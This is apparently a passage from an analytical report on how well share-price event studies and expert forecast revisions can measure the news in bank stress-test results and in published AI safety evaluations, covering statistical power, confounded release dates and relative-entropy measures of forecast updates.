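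But a handful of tests cannot show that governance mattered more than anything else. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* compares eight US and European exercises on about twenty design features, from who ran the test to whether examiners checked the banks' assets first. A regression cannot estimate each feature's separate effect because there are more features than exercises. A match between one feature and the reactions could also be due to chance. If twenty yes-or-no features were spread randomly over seven exercises, there would be a 27 percent chance that at least one perfectly separated the exercise with the negative reaction from the other six.

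Researchers have explained the same contrast in different ways. Steffen's *Robustness, Validity, and Significance of the ECB's Asset Quality Review* (2014) attributes the success of the 2009 US test to a severe scenario, the offer of public capital and sufficient disclosure. The severity of the scenario, at least, is a technical feature, and Candelon and Sy classify disclosure as one too. We cannot tell from Candelon and Sy's share-price reactions which explanation is right.

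Governance is also a poor explanation for how reactions changed over time. US reactions shrank after 2009 even though the Federal Reserve kept its authority over the banks. In Europe, the coordinators were weak in both 2010 and 2011, but Candelon and Sy found a significant fall only in 2011. Calmer US markets and a worsening European debt crisis explain both changes more simply.

The 2011 fall is itself uncertain, since Petrella and Resti found a small, insignificant average gain for the same release.

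Longer windows include more unrelated news. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* judges success partly by how financial companies' shares performed over the following months. In the 160 days after the 2009 US results, these shares rose by 19.1 percent, and after the 2011 European results they fell by 21.7 percent. But US financial shares also fell by 20.5 percent after the March 2011 CCAR release, which contained no bank-by-bank results. Both 2011 periods include the turmoil of that August, which explains the losses much better than either stress test does.

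Moya adds tests from 2016 to 2021 and again finds more reaction in the US than in Europe. In 2019, however, tested US banks gained 2.3 percent and untested ones 2.4 percent, which looks more like a reaction to news about the whole industry than to the banks' test results. Moya attributes the significant European reaction of 2021 mainly to fuller disclosure, a feature that Candelon and Sy thought less important.

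### Belief and accuracy

A price reaction depends both on how surprising a result is and on how much investors trust it. Suppose they move only part of the way from their own estimate to the supervisor's:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (published result − old estimate)

Investors give the supervisor's result a weight w, which runs from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they accept it completely. Suppose they expect a bank to have a capital gap of €10 billion, the supervisor publishes a gap of €2 billion, and w is 0.25. Their new estimate is €8 billion. If each euro of gap costs shareholders 50 cents, the bank's value rises by €1 billion.

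It would rise by the same €1 billion if investors had expected a gap of €4 billion and fully trusted the result. It would not change if they ignored the supervisor or had expected exactly €2 billion. This means w can't be calculated from the share price alone, but it can be calculated from analysts' estimates of the gap before and after the release. If those estimates fall from €10 billion to €8 billion when the published gap is €2 billion, w is 2/8, or 0.25.

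The table shows what other evidence would help.

| Price reaction | Possible reading | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Investors expected the results | Forecasts made beforehand match the results bank by bank |
| None | Investors disbelieved the results | Earlier forecasts and rival estimates differ from the results, and analysts keep their forecasts afterwards |
| None on average | Good and bad news cancelled out | Returns are unusually dispersed across banks, and their signs match the surprises |
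| Clear | Investors believed accurate results | Later losses match the projections, and distress is more common at banks with weak results |
| Clear | Investors believed inaccurate results | Banks with good results get into trouble about as often as the others |
| Clear | Investors reacted to help, payouts or strictness | The reaction is largest at the banks that these affect most, whatever their projected losses |

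The European tests show that investors can believe a test much more or much less than its accuracy warrants. Alves and colleagues found that tested banks' shares gained about 4 percent after the 2010 results. Later that year, Ireland asked the European authorities and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue, although the test had indicated that EU banks could withstand a severe downturn. In 2014, average share prices hardly reacted, yet *Back testing European stress tests* found that the projections predicted banks' later losses well.

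The Belgian bank Dexia passed the test in July 2011 and needed a rescue within months. This badly damaged the test's reputation, but one case cannot show how accurate the other 89 results were. Moreover, the test measured capital, and a bank can run out of cash while its capital still looks adequate. A fairer check would compare how often banks with good and bad results later got into trouble.

Other evidence suggests that creditors doubted the 2011 results. Steffen reports that continuing worries about banks' solvency disrupted short-term funding markets that autumn. But the debt crisis had worsened by then, so lenders could have believed the July results and still changed their minds by October.

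Disbelief also cannot explain why shares would fall when the results came out, because prices should not have moved if investors ignored the results. A fall requires bad news, which could have come from the exposure data, the debt crisis, or the test's leniency. The 2011 test found a total shortfall of only €2.5 billion, and investors may have inferred that supervisors would not make weak banks raise capital.

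Rival estimates can show whether investors had a reason to doubt the official figures. Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014), in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, compared official results with a measure built from share prices and balance sheets. In simplified form:

shortfall = k × total assets after a crash − market value of equity after the crash

Here k is the share of total assets that a bank should fund with equity. Suppose a bank has debts of €950 billion and shares worth €50 billion, and the model predicts that the shares would lose 60 percent in a crash. The equity would then be worth €20 billion and total assets €970 billion. With k at 5 percent, the bank would need €48.5 billion of equity, so it would be €28.5 billion short.

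The bank might still pass an official test. If it has €250 billion of risk-weighted assets and the minimum is 5.5 percent, it needs only €13.75 billion of capital. It has €20 billion left after the scenario, so it passes comfortably. Acharya and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the official tests and their own measure to the risk weights, under which some assets are assumed to need very little capital.

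According to Global Finance's *European Banking*, Steffen pointed out that Deutsche Bank, for example, held more than €200 billion of government debt, which the ECB had counted as only €5 billion of risk-weighted assets. At a 5.5 percent minimum, that debt would require €275 million of capital, compared with €11 billion if it counted in full. Acharya and Steffen estimated that the bank was €77 billion short of capital in their most severe scenario, while the ECB found no shortfall in its adverse scenario.

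A large gap between the two estimates does not prove that the official one is wrong. Acharya and Steffen used a different scenario and may have required too much capital. Estimates based on share prices also reflect the market's mistakes. If investors are too pessimistic about a bank, its low share price produces a large estimated shortfall. Agreement between such an estimate and the share price is therefore not independent evidence, and researchers need data on later losses to judge which estimate was right.

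A reaction that contradicts the test's verdict may sometimes be more informative than one that follows it. *Market Information in Banking Supervision* (Ding, Guembel and Ozanne, 2024) presents a model in which traders can profit by finding weak banks that wrongly passed. Their trading lowers those banks' share prices, which alerts creditors. In the model, markets do not correct the opposite error, in which a sound bank wrongly fails the test. If the model is right, a fall in a passing bank's share price can be a useful warning about the bank, and a researcher should not simply count it as evidence that the test contained no information.

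### Who wrote the studies

Many of these researchers worked for institutions that ran the tests. Peristiani, Morgan, Savino and Wang were at the New York Fed, and Guerrieri and Modugno were at the Federal Reserve Board. The ECB published the study by Georgescu and colleagues, and the French banking supervisor published a version of *Back testing European stress tests*. Glasserman, by contrast, was at Columbia University.

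Share prices are public, so these authors could hardly have invented a reaction, but they chose the event windows, market indexes and significance tests, and how to present their findings. Guerrieri and Modugno write that their findings "back the use of stress tests by central banks". The findings show that investors responded to the stress-test results, but not that publishing those results does more good than harm.

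Researchers outside the supervisory agencies have reached some of the same conclusions. Ahnert and colleagues, who worked at universities and the Boston Consulting Group, found gains at banks that passed and losses at banks that failed. *Market reactions to the implementation of the Banking Union in Europe* (2019), a university study, found that CDS spreads fell around events connected with the 2014 Comprehensive Assessment.

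Official researchers did not always find what might have suited their employers. For example, the Dutch central bank, part of the system of central banks behind the 2014 assessment, published Sahin and de Haan's finding that markets showed no general reaction. Some bias in either direction is hard to rule out with so few studies, but differences in event windows and significance tests explain more of the disagreement than where the researchers worked.

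## Whether market prices could measure the news in AI test disclosures

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how the model performed in tests. Some of those tests check whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and others check whether it deceives its users. An AI test disclosure is any result of such a test published by the developer or an outside evaluator. The UK and US governments' AI Safety Institutes tested OpenAI's model o1 before its public release in 2024 (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*). Some disclosures resemble a stress test's verdict. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI designated its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

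Researchers could try to measure the news in these disclosures as they did for banks. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), an event study needs companies with traded shares, announcements with public dates, and a window short enough to contain no other important news. The bank studies also benefited from comparable results for many banks at once, and the best of them had some measure of what investors expected.

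### How far AI disclosures meet the conditions

No company whose main business was developing the most advanced AI models had publicly traded shares until Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI is still private. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not list until it could make "confident safety decisions". The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts an OpenAI listing in 2027 at the earliest.

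Anthropic's shares haven't traded long enough for an event study. They opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so the early days are a poor guide to normal behaviour. Flannery and colleagues used a 120-day estimation window for banks, ending ten days before the event. To do the same for Anthropic, a researcher would have to wait for a release in late May 2027. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing shareholders have agreed not to sell for up to 180 days. That period ends around 18 May, so a wave of selling could move the price just as the first usable release arrives.

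Investors can also bet on a developer indirectly, by trading the shares of companies that own large stakes in it. SoftBank's shares fell 13 percent in one day on reports that OpenAI would delay its listing, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. This is an anecdote, and the figure isn't adjusted for the market's movement, but it shows that SoftBank's price can respond to news about OpenAI. The link is much weaker for most shareholders. If a stake in a developer makes up 5 percent of a company's value, a 10 percent fall in the developer's value lowers the company's shares by only 0.5 percent.

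Most AI disclosures have a date, though the recorded date can be off by a day or two. Andrews and Farboodi date Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20 June 2024, but the company's post is dated 21 June. They date xAI's Grok 3 to 17 February 2025, two days before its official announcement. A two-day error can put the news outside a three-day window, as may have happened in one study of the 2014 US stress test.

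AI disclosures are much harder to compare than bank stress-test results. AI developers choose many of their own tests and publish the results when they release a model, so usually only one company reports on a given date. A researcher therefore cannot run a regression across companies and has to combine releases over several years, during which the tests change. The sample is also selective, because developers can withhold results. The cybersecurity guide warns of the same problem in event studies of data breaches, which leave out every breach that a company never announced.

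Expectations are also hard to measure. Analysts forecast companies' earnings, but there is no comparable set of published forecasts for how a model will do on a dangerous-capability test. Expert forecasts might fill this gap, but they would have to be made before the result comes in. Some people also see the model early. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. If word of a result spreads among investors during that week, the price moves before the event window opens.

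### What researchers have measured so far

Existing studies cover model releases, claims about what AI can do, and accidents involving AI, but none isolates the market reaction to a published safety test.

Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds, whose prices depend on investors' expectations for the whole economy. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. For a ten-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the yield raises the price by about 1 percent.

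To check whether the fall could be due to chance, the study repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the fall was significant at the 5 percent level in the window of 15 trading days either side of a release, but not in the window of 30 days either side. In a second test, which allows for developers timing releases in response to one another, the fall in the shorter window was significant only at the 10 percent level.

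These windows are far longer than the ones in the bank studies, so they include a lot of other news. For example, GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The result stays significant when any single date is dropped, but not when some pairs or triples are. The windows also overlap. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, and with 30 days either side, the average trading day that year falls into nearly four windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to divide the movement among the releases, but this works fully only if every release has the same effect.

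They also checked whether yields responded to the content of the news. On the forecasting website Metaculus, users' median date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases, and yields fell significantly only around those 17. Over the shorter window, yields on bonds of 10 to 20 years had a rank correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 with the change in the forecast date. Over the longer window, it was 0.15 to 0.25 and not significant.

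This is decent evidence that bond investors respond to AI progress, but it is hard to say what they concluded. In simple economic theory, both faster growth and a greater risk of human extinction should raise yields, because people who expect to be richer or to die soon have less reason to save. But yields fell. Taken literally, the authors' model implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or an economy without scarcity, by 0.098 points. The authors also discuss explanations in which yields fell even though growth expectations rose, for instance because AI makes wealthy people richer and they put much of the money into safe bonds.

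A change in investors' estimate of the risk of human extinction cannot by itself explain the movements in bond prices. Ordinary government bonds and inflation-protected ones would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that estimate alone would have moved their prices in the same proportion. Instead, long-dated ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected ones.

The choice of releases matters too. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), reproduced the fall in yields but found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median release of an open-weight (downloadable) model. Including those releases made the cumulative effect hard to distinguish from zero. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results change little when they add the open-weight developers Meta and DeepSeek, so the disagreement is not settled.

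The evidence from share prices is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and the AI chipmaker Nvidia mostly behaved as they did around random dates. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, compared companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use grows with companies whose shares do not. Around releases by leading developers, the first group outperformed the second by 1.7 percent over five days. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the difference was 0.9 percent, significant only at the 10 percent level. The first group also outperformed by 0.34 percent in weeks without a release, so about 1.4 points of the unadjusted 1.7 percent were specific to release weeks. Borri and colleagues also cite a study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, which found that the companies whose work AI could affect the most outperformed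 others by about 5 percent after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT.

A smaller study in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looks at news that Anthropic's models could help modernise old business software. It covers 31 companies and dates the main event to 24 February 2026. Over the three days centred on that date, shares in eight companies that sell maintenance and modernisation services lost 6.39 percent relative to a group of software companies. Leaving out 23 February, the loss was only 0.92 percent, so about 86 percent of the fall came on that day, when CNBC covered the story. The paper, which calls its findings exploratory, treats the results for different windows as broadly consistent because the service companies did worst in all of them. But a reader who saw only the two-day figure would think little had happened.

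Its benchmark is also questionable, because AI news can affect the seven software and infrastructure companies in it, which include Salesforce and Adobe. The method may then subtract part of the reaction, as with the index of financial shares in the 2009 bank study. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) point out in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* that a study instead overstates the effect if its benchmark contains rivals that gain from a company's bad news. AI news can affect so many industries that a benchmark that it doesn't affect is harder to find than it was for banks.

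Press accounts from February 2026 suggest how widely the effect of an AI release on share prices can spread. After Anthropic released add-ons for legal, sales and other office work, an index of US software shares fell by nearly 5 percent in a week and Thomson Reuters by 18 percent in a day, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. Days later, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*). Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) attributes a fall in the shares of financial service companies to the model's financial abilities. These are raw price changes, and the explanations for them come from journalists. Because the two products came out in one week, it would be hard to separate their effects even with a proper event study.

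The evidence on accidents is weaker. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21 percent after AI incidents at five US financial companies. With so few companies, one unrelated collapse could produce most of that average. Research on cyber incidents gives another reason for caution. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) found abnormal returns that were significant at the 1 percent level with ordinary standard errors, but not with standard errors that allowed for shares moving together.

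### Product news and safety news arrive together

A system card usually comes out with the model it describes. If investors raise a developer's value by 4 percent because the model writes better software, and lower it by 1 percent because of a worrying test result, the shares rise by 3 percent. An event study would measure the 3 percent rise but could not separate the two effects.

Researchers studying the 2011 European stress test faced a similar problem, but they could compare dozens of banks with different combinations of verdict and data. With AI models, the two kinds of news also tend to go together, because a model that is better at writing software is often better at finding ways to break into it.

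Suppose every extra point on a test of hacking ability comes with an extra point on a test of programming. Investors add 0.20 percent to the developer's value for each programming point and subtract 0.05 percent for each hacking point, because they expect restrictions and lawsuits. Across many releases, the shares rise by 0.15 percent for each extra hacking point. A researcher who looked only at the hacking scores would conclude that investors reward hacking ability. Adding the programming scores to the regression would not separate the two effects, because the scores always move together.

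A verdict such as Critical is just as ambiguous. The developer may have to limit who can use the model, which would reduce sales, but investors also learn that the model is unusually capable.

The solution is to publish test results and product news on different dates, as the Federal Reserve's two-stage releases did with news about safety and payouts. A developer could publish its test results some days before or after it releases the model and its commercial details. Outside evaluators often publish their reports on a separate date already. Such a report would still contain some product news, but investors who had already used the model for a month would learn less from it about the model's commercial value.

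### Prices leave out most harm to other people

A stress test measures losses that would fall first on the bank's shareholders, whereas many AI tests measure harm that would fall mainly on people other than the developer's shareholders.

Suppose a test reveals an extra 1 percent chance that a model will cause an accident costing the public $500 billion, and that courts would make the developer pay $20 billion of it. The expected harm to the public is $5 billion, but shareholders expect to lose only 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, so a loss of that size would lower the price by 0.015 percent. Even if the company had to pay for all the damage, the fall would be less than 0.4 percent.

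The price might react more if investors expected the result to delay a product or lead to new regulation. That reaction would measure the disclosure's commercial consequences, which need not be proportional to the danger. A minor result that delays a popular product could cost shareholders more than a serious one that leads to no delay or regulation.

At Anthropic, the share-price reaction would also depend on how investors expect its directors to respond. The Tech Portal reports that the co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes and that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh other interests against profit. If they withheld a model because of a bad test result, outside shareholders could not overrule them. A fall in the share price might then mean that investors thought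 the model was dangerous, or only that they expected the directors to be cautious.

Government bonds avoid part of this problem because their value depends on the future of everyone who might hold them. But they are a very imprecise way to judge a single test. In the model used by Andrews and Farboodi, yields rise by roughly 0.01 percentage points when the yearly risk of extinction rises by 0.01 points. If yields typically move by 0.06 points in a day, nobody could detect that rise, even though an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction every year would be terrible news.

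### How large a reaction would have to be

Suppose the abnormal return on a developer's shares has a standard deviation of 3 percent a day. For a one-day reaction to be significant at the 5 percent level, it must exceed:

1.96 × 3 = 5.9 percent

At a market value of $1.3 trillion, a 5.9 percent effect is about $76 billion. To be detected, a test result would have to change investors' estimate of Anthropic's value by more than the $60 billion that an average large US bank was worth in the stress-test studies. An effect of exactly 5.9 percent would still go undetected half the time because of ordinary noise. The effect would have to be about 8.4 percent to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

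Using more companies helps less than one might expect. Suppose a result about hacking ability affects 20 cybersecurity companies, each with the same standard deviation of 3 percent. If their abnormal returns were independent, their average would have to move by only 1.3 percent. But shares in one industry move together, and if the correlation between any two is 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is:

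3 × √((1 + 19 × 0.5) / 20) = 2.17 percent

The average must therefore move by 1.96 × 2.17, or about 4.3 percent. With a thousand such companies, it would still have to move by nearly 4.2 percent.

Comparing two groups is more effective, as it was for weak and strong European banks in 2014. Suppose the researcher divides the 20 companies into ten that the result should hurt and ten that it should not. Subtracting one average from the other removes the shared movement:

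3 × √(2 × (1 − 0.5) / 10) = 0.95 percent

A difference of about 1.9 percent is now enough. The researcher has to choose the groups before seeing the returns, because afterward it is easy to pick ten companies that fell and think of a reason why they should have fallen.

Averaging over more disclosure dates also helps. If one developer's shares move an average of 1.5 percent in the same direction after each disclosure, it would take about 16 separate disclosures for that average to reach the threshold. Anthropic released four major models in 2025, by Andrews and Farboodi's count. At that rate, 16 releases would take four years, and both the models and the tests would be very different by then.

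### Which disclosures a study could use

| Disclosure | What prices could measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| System card published with a new model | Reaction to the whole release | Product news and test results have the same date |
| Outside evaluation of an Anthropic model, published separately | Expected effect on Anthropic's profits | Few dates and noisy shares |
| Delay or restriction of a model because of a test | Expected cost to shareholders | It may also reveal how capable the model is |
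| Any test of an OpenAI model, while OpenAI is private | Part of the effect, through shareholders such as SoftBank | The stake is only part of SoftBank's value |
| Test of hacking ability, published separately | Expected gains and losses at other companies | The researcher must identify the exposed companies beforehand |
| Test for a rare catastrophe | Very little | Shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm |

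The most promising candidate is a separately published test of hacking ability, because the share prices of possible victims can reflect some of the harm that the developer's own share price doesn't. If a result convinced investors that a model made it much easier to break into payment companies, those companies' shares should fall relative to those of similar businesses that hold less valuable data. A clear difference would be evidence that the result told investors something new. If prices didn't respond, any of the explanations that applied to banks could apply here too, or most of the expected harm could fall on people and organisations without traded shares.

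## Whether expert forecasts could measure the news in AI test disclosures

A developer's share price reflects a test result only to the extent that the result affects profits. Experts can forecast harm to the public as well as profits, so a researcher can ask them for the probability of a particular harm just before the release and again just after. The change measures what they learned. This method also works for developers without traded shares. The earlier forecasts record what the experts expected, which the bank studies had to infer from share prices or past results.

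### Measuring a revision

Suppose an expert sees a 30 percent chance that criminals will use a new AI model in a major cyberattack within a year. After reading the test results, the expert raises it to 60 percent. The standard measure of such a change is relative entropy. If q is the earlier probability and p the later one, the information gained, in bits, is:

information = p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

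0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.3) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.7) = 0.60 − 0.32 = 0.28 bits

The formula gives the improvement in accuracy that an expert expects from revising a forecast. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Moving from 30 to 60 percent raises the score by 1 bit if the attack happens and lowers it by 0.81 bits if it doesn't. The expert now gives the attack a 60 percent chance, so the expected improvement is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.28 bits. Researchers can later check whether scores did improve. If scores got worse over many such revisions, the disclosures misled the experts.

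The simpler measure, the distance the forecast moved (30 percentage points), is a poor measure of information, as Frankel and Kamenica (2019) show in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*. If an expert starts at 50 percent and learns the truth all at once, the forecast moves 50 points. If a test result first moves it to 60 percent, the truth then moves it another 40 points with probability 0.6 or 60 points with probability 0.4, an average of 48. The expected total is then 58 points, although the expert learned the same thing. Measured by distance, a developer could seem to publish more news just by releasing it in instalments. With relative entropy, the expected total is 1 bit either way.

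However, more bits do not always mean more useful news. A regulator who would restrict a model once the risk passed 50 percent cares about a move from 30 to 60 percent but not about one from 60 to 90, even though the second move is larger in bits (0.33).

Gains in bits also become tiny when probabilities are low. A forecaster who lowers a risk estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 percent gains only 0.0003 bits. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by dividing the information a forecaster expects from a question by the most the forecaster could expect to gain, which is the value of knowing the answer for certain. That maximum is 0.88 bits at 30 percent and 0.029 bits at 0.3 percent. Dividing the two revisions above by these maximums gives 31 percent and 0.9 percent.

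Their method can also estimate how much news to expect from a test before it is run. Suppose an expert puts the risk of a major attack at 10 percent, and would raise that estimate to 26 percent if a test found a dangerous capability and lower it to 6 percent if it didn't. The finding would provide 0.15 bits of information and the clean result 0.015. If the expert thinks the test has a 20 percent chance of finding a dangerous capability, the expected information is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.015, or about 0.04 bits. There is an 80 percent chance that the published result would contain very little news, much like a stress test that every bank passes.

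As with bank shares, averages can hide opposite reactions. In this invented example, expert A starts at 10 percent and expert B at 50.

| After the release | Expert A | Expert B | Average forecast | Average information | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 10% | 50% | 30% | 0 | 40 points |
| They converge | 25% | 35% | 30% | 0.10 bits | 10 points |
| They diverge | 5% | 55% | 30% | 0.02 bits | 50 points |

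The average forecast is the same in all three cases. Relative entropy detects the revisions because it is never negative, and the gap between the experts' forecasts shows whether they converged or diverged, which neither of the other measures does. If the experts converge, the result has probably settled part of their argument, whereas divergence means they interpret it differently.

The average revision is still worth reporting because it shows whether experts raised or lowered their estimates of the risk. Over many disclosures, it should be close to zero. If experts raise their estimates after nearly every disclosure, they could have predicted the next increase and should have included it in their earlier forecasts.

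### What existing surveys measured

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). One of its questions concerns METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 80 percent time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed 80 percent of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model spends working. METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 80 percent.

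Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80 percent horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

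The median expert expected growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over eight months, or 1.18 doublings. A single update raised the figure to 3.1 hours, or 1.05 doublings, which is almost 90 percent of that growth. This suggests that progress was faster than the experts expected, but it does not measure how much they learned on 8 May. An expert who expected one big jump in the spring and little growth afterwards would also have answered 3.4 hours. Some people may have answered after METR's update, since the survey stayed open for three more days. To measure how much the experts revised their forecasts, the institute would have had to ask the same people again.

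Revisions in the same panel partly cancelled out. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The average forecast rose by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, but 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point. The surveys were nine months apart, so these changes cannot be tied to any one disclosure.

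The closest thing to a before-and-after study is about a laboratory experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks, and randomly chose half of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters predicted before the results were known. The table shows the percentage of novices completing all three core tasks.

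| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the group with AI models, 5.2 percent succeeded, compared with a median forecast of 27 percent, so the surprise was about −22 percentage points. The result was more surprising about the difficulty of the tasks than about the benefit of AI. The median forecasts implied that AI models would multiply the success rate by about 2.25. The trial's estimate was 0.79, but only four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' figure. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, again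 with a wide range. Forecasters therefore had good reason to lower their predicted success rates, but less reason to conclude that AI doesn't help.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Their forecasts of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 changed only a little, with the median falling from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. If the 35 who changed their forecasts had been equally likely to move either way, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

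The drop in the forecasts probably wasn't random, but the trial may not have caused it. The forecasters had also seen three months of other news and each other's answers, either of which could have moved many of them in the same direction. The range of forecasts also narrowed considerably, which Parry and colleagues attribute to both the trial's results and the forecasters seeing each other's predictions.

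If the results caused the revisions, the people they surprised most should have revised most. In the published figures, six of the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately lowered their outbreak forecast, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40 percent of each group. This rough check doesn't support the idea that surprise drove the revisions, though 15 people are too few to rule out a real difference.

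A trial can also contain substantial news but barely change the outbreak forecast, because an outbreak depends on much more than laboratory skill. When Parry and colleagues asked about a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median outbreak forecast rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Researchers should therefore ask about several outcomes, including some close to what the test measures.

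People may also revise less than they say they will. In an earlier survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent. The figure rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it within months. When Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group, the median was still 0.3 percent. The second group may not have heard about o3 or may have thought less of the test, so this is only a hint, but it is a reason to prefer observed revisions to hypothetical ones.

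Forecasts about the distant future seem especially hard to change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics studied and debated the subject for eight weeks. The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said the arguments had not caused their revisions. Both groups said that a finding of dangerous capabilities by METR or a similar organisation would matter to them, but the institute calculated that the answer to even one of the best questions it found would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

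Forecasting platforms could provide more frequent data. The Metaculus question *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* is about METR's own measurements, so a researcher could compare the crowd's forecast before and after METR publishes a result. Andrews and Farboodi used changes in a Metaculus forecast around whole model releases. But users update their forecasts when they like, so a change in the crowd's forecast depends partly on who visited the site that day.

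### Why survey answers can mislead

Unlike investors, survey respondents don't risk losing money when they ignore news and repeat an old answer. Researchers can pay them for accuracy, but only if the outcome becomes known reasonably soon. The answer to the institute's panel question about artificial general intelligence, for example, depends on whether most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists. Respondents may wait decades for the outcome, and they have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

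Some experts may also know a result before its release, in which case their forecasts would not change on release day, however important the result. The institute's panel includes industry leaders, and a developer's employees may hear about a result weeks early. Those employees may also want the model to look safe. A researcher should ask participants about early access and conflicts of interest, and separately report the forecasts of those who have either.

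*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, framing effects and selection bias among the limitations of expert surveys. It suggests that surveying the same panel repeatedly may help separate real revisions from noise. But repeated questions can also cause anchoring, because people tend to stay close to their first answer. Some of the 30 forecasters who left their outbreak estimate unchanged may have considered the trial and found it irrelevant, while others may have just repeated their earlier answer. Respondents may also revise too much if they guess the purpose of the study and feel they ought to change their estimates.

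AI forecasters could avoid anchoring, since a researcher can ask a model the second question without showing it the first answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but did worse on conditional ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. It is also unclear how well models revise their forecasts. In one test in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), giving models the current human forecast did not measurably improve their performance.

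### A randomised experiment

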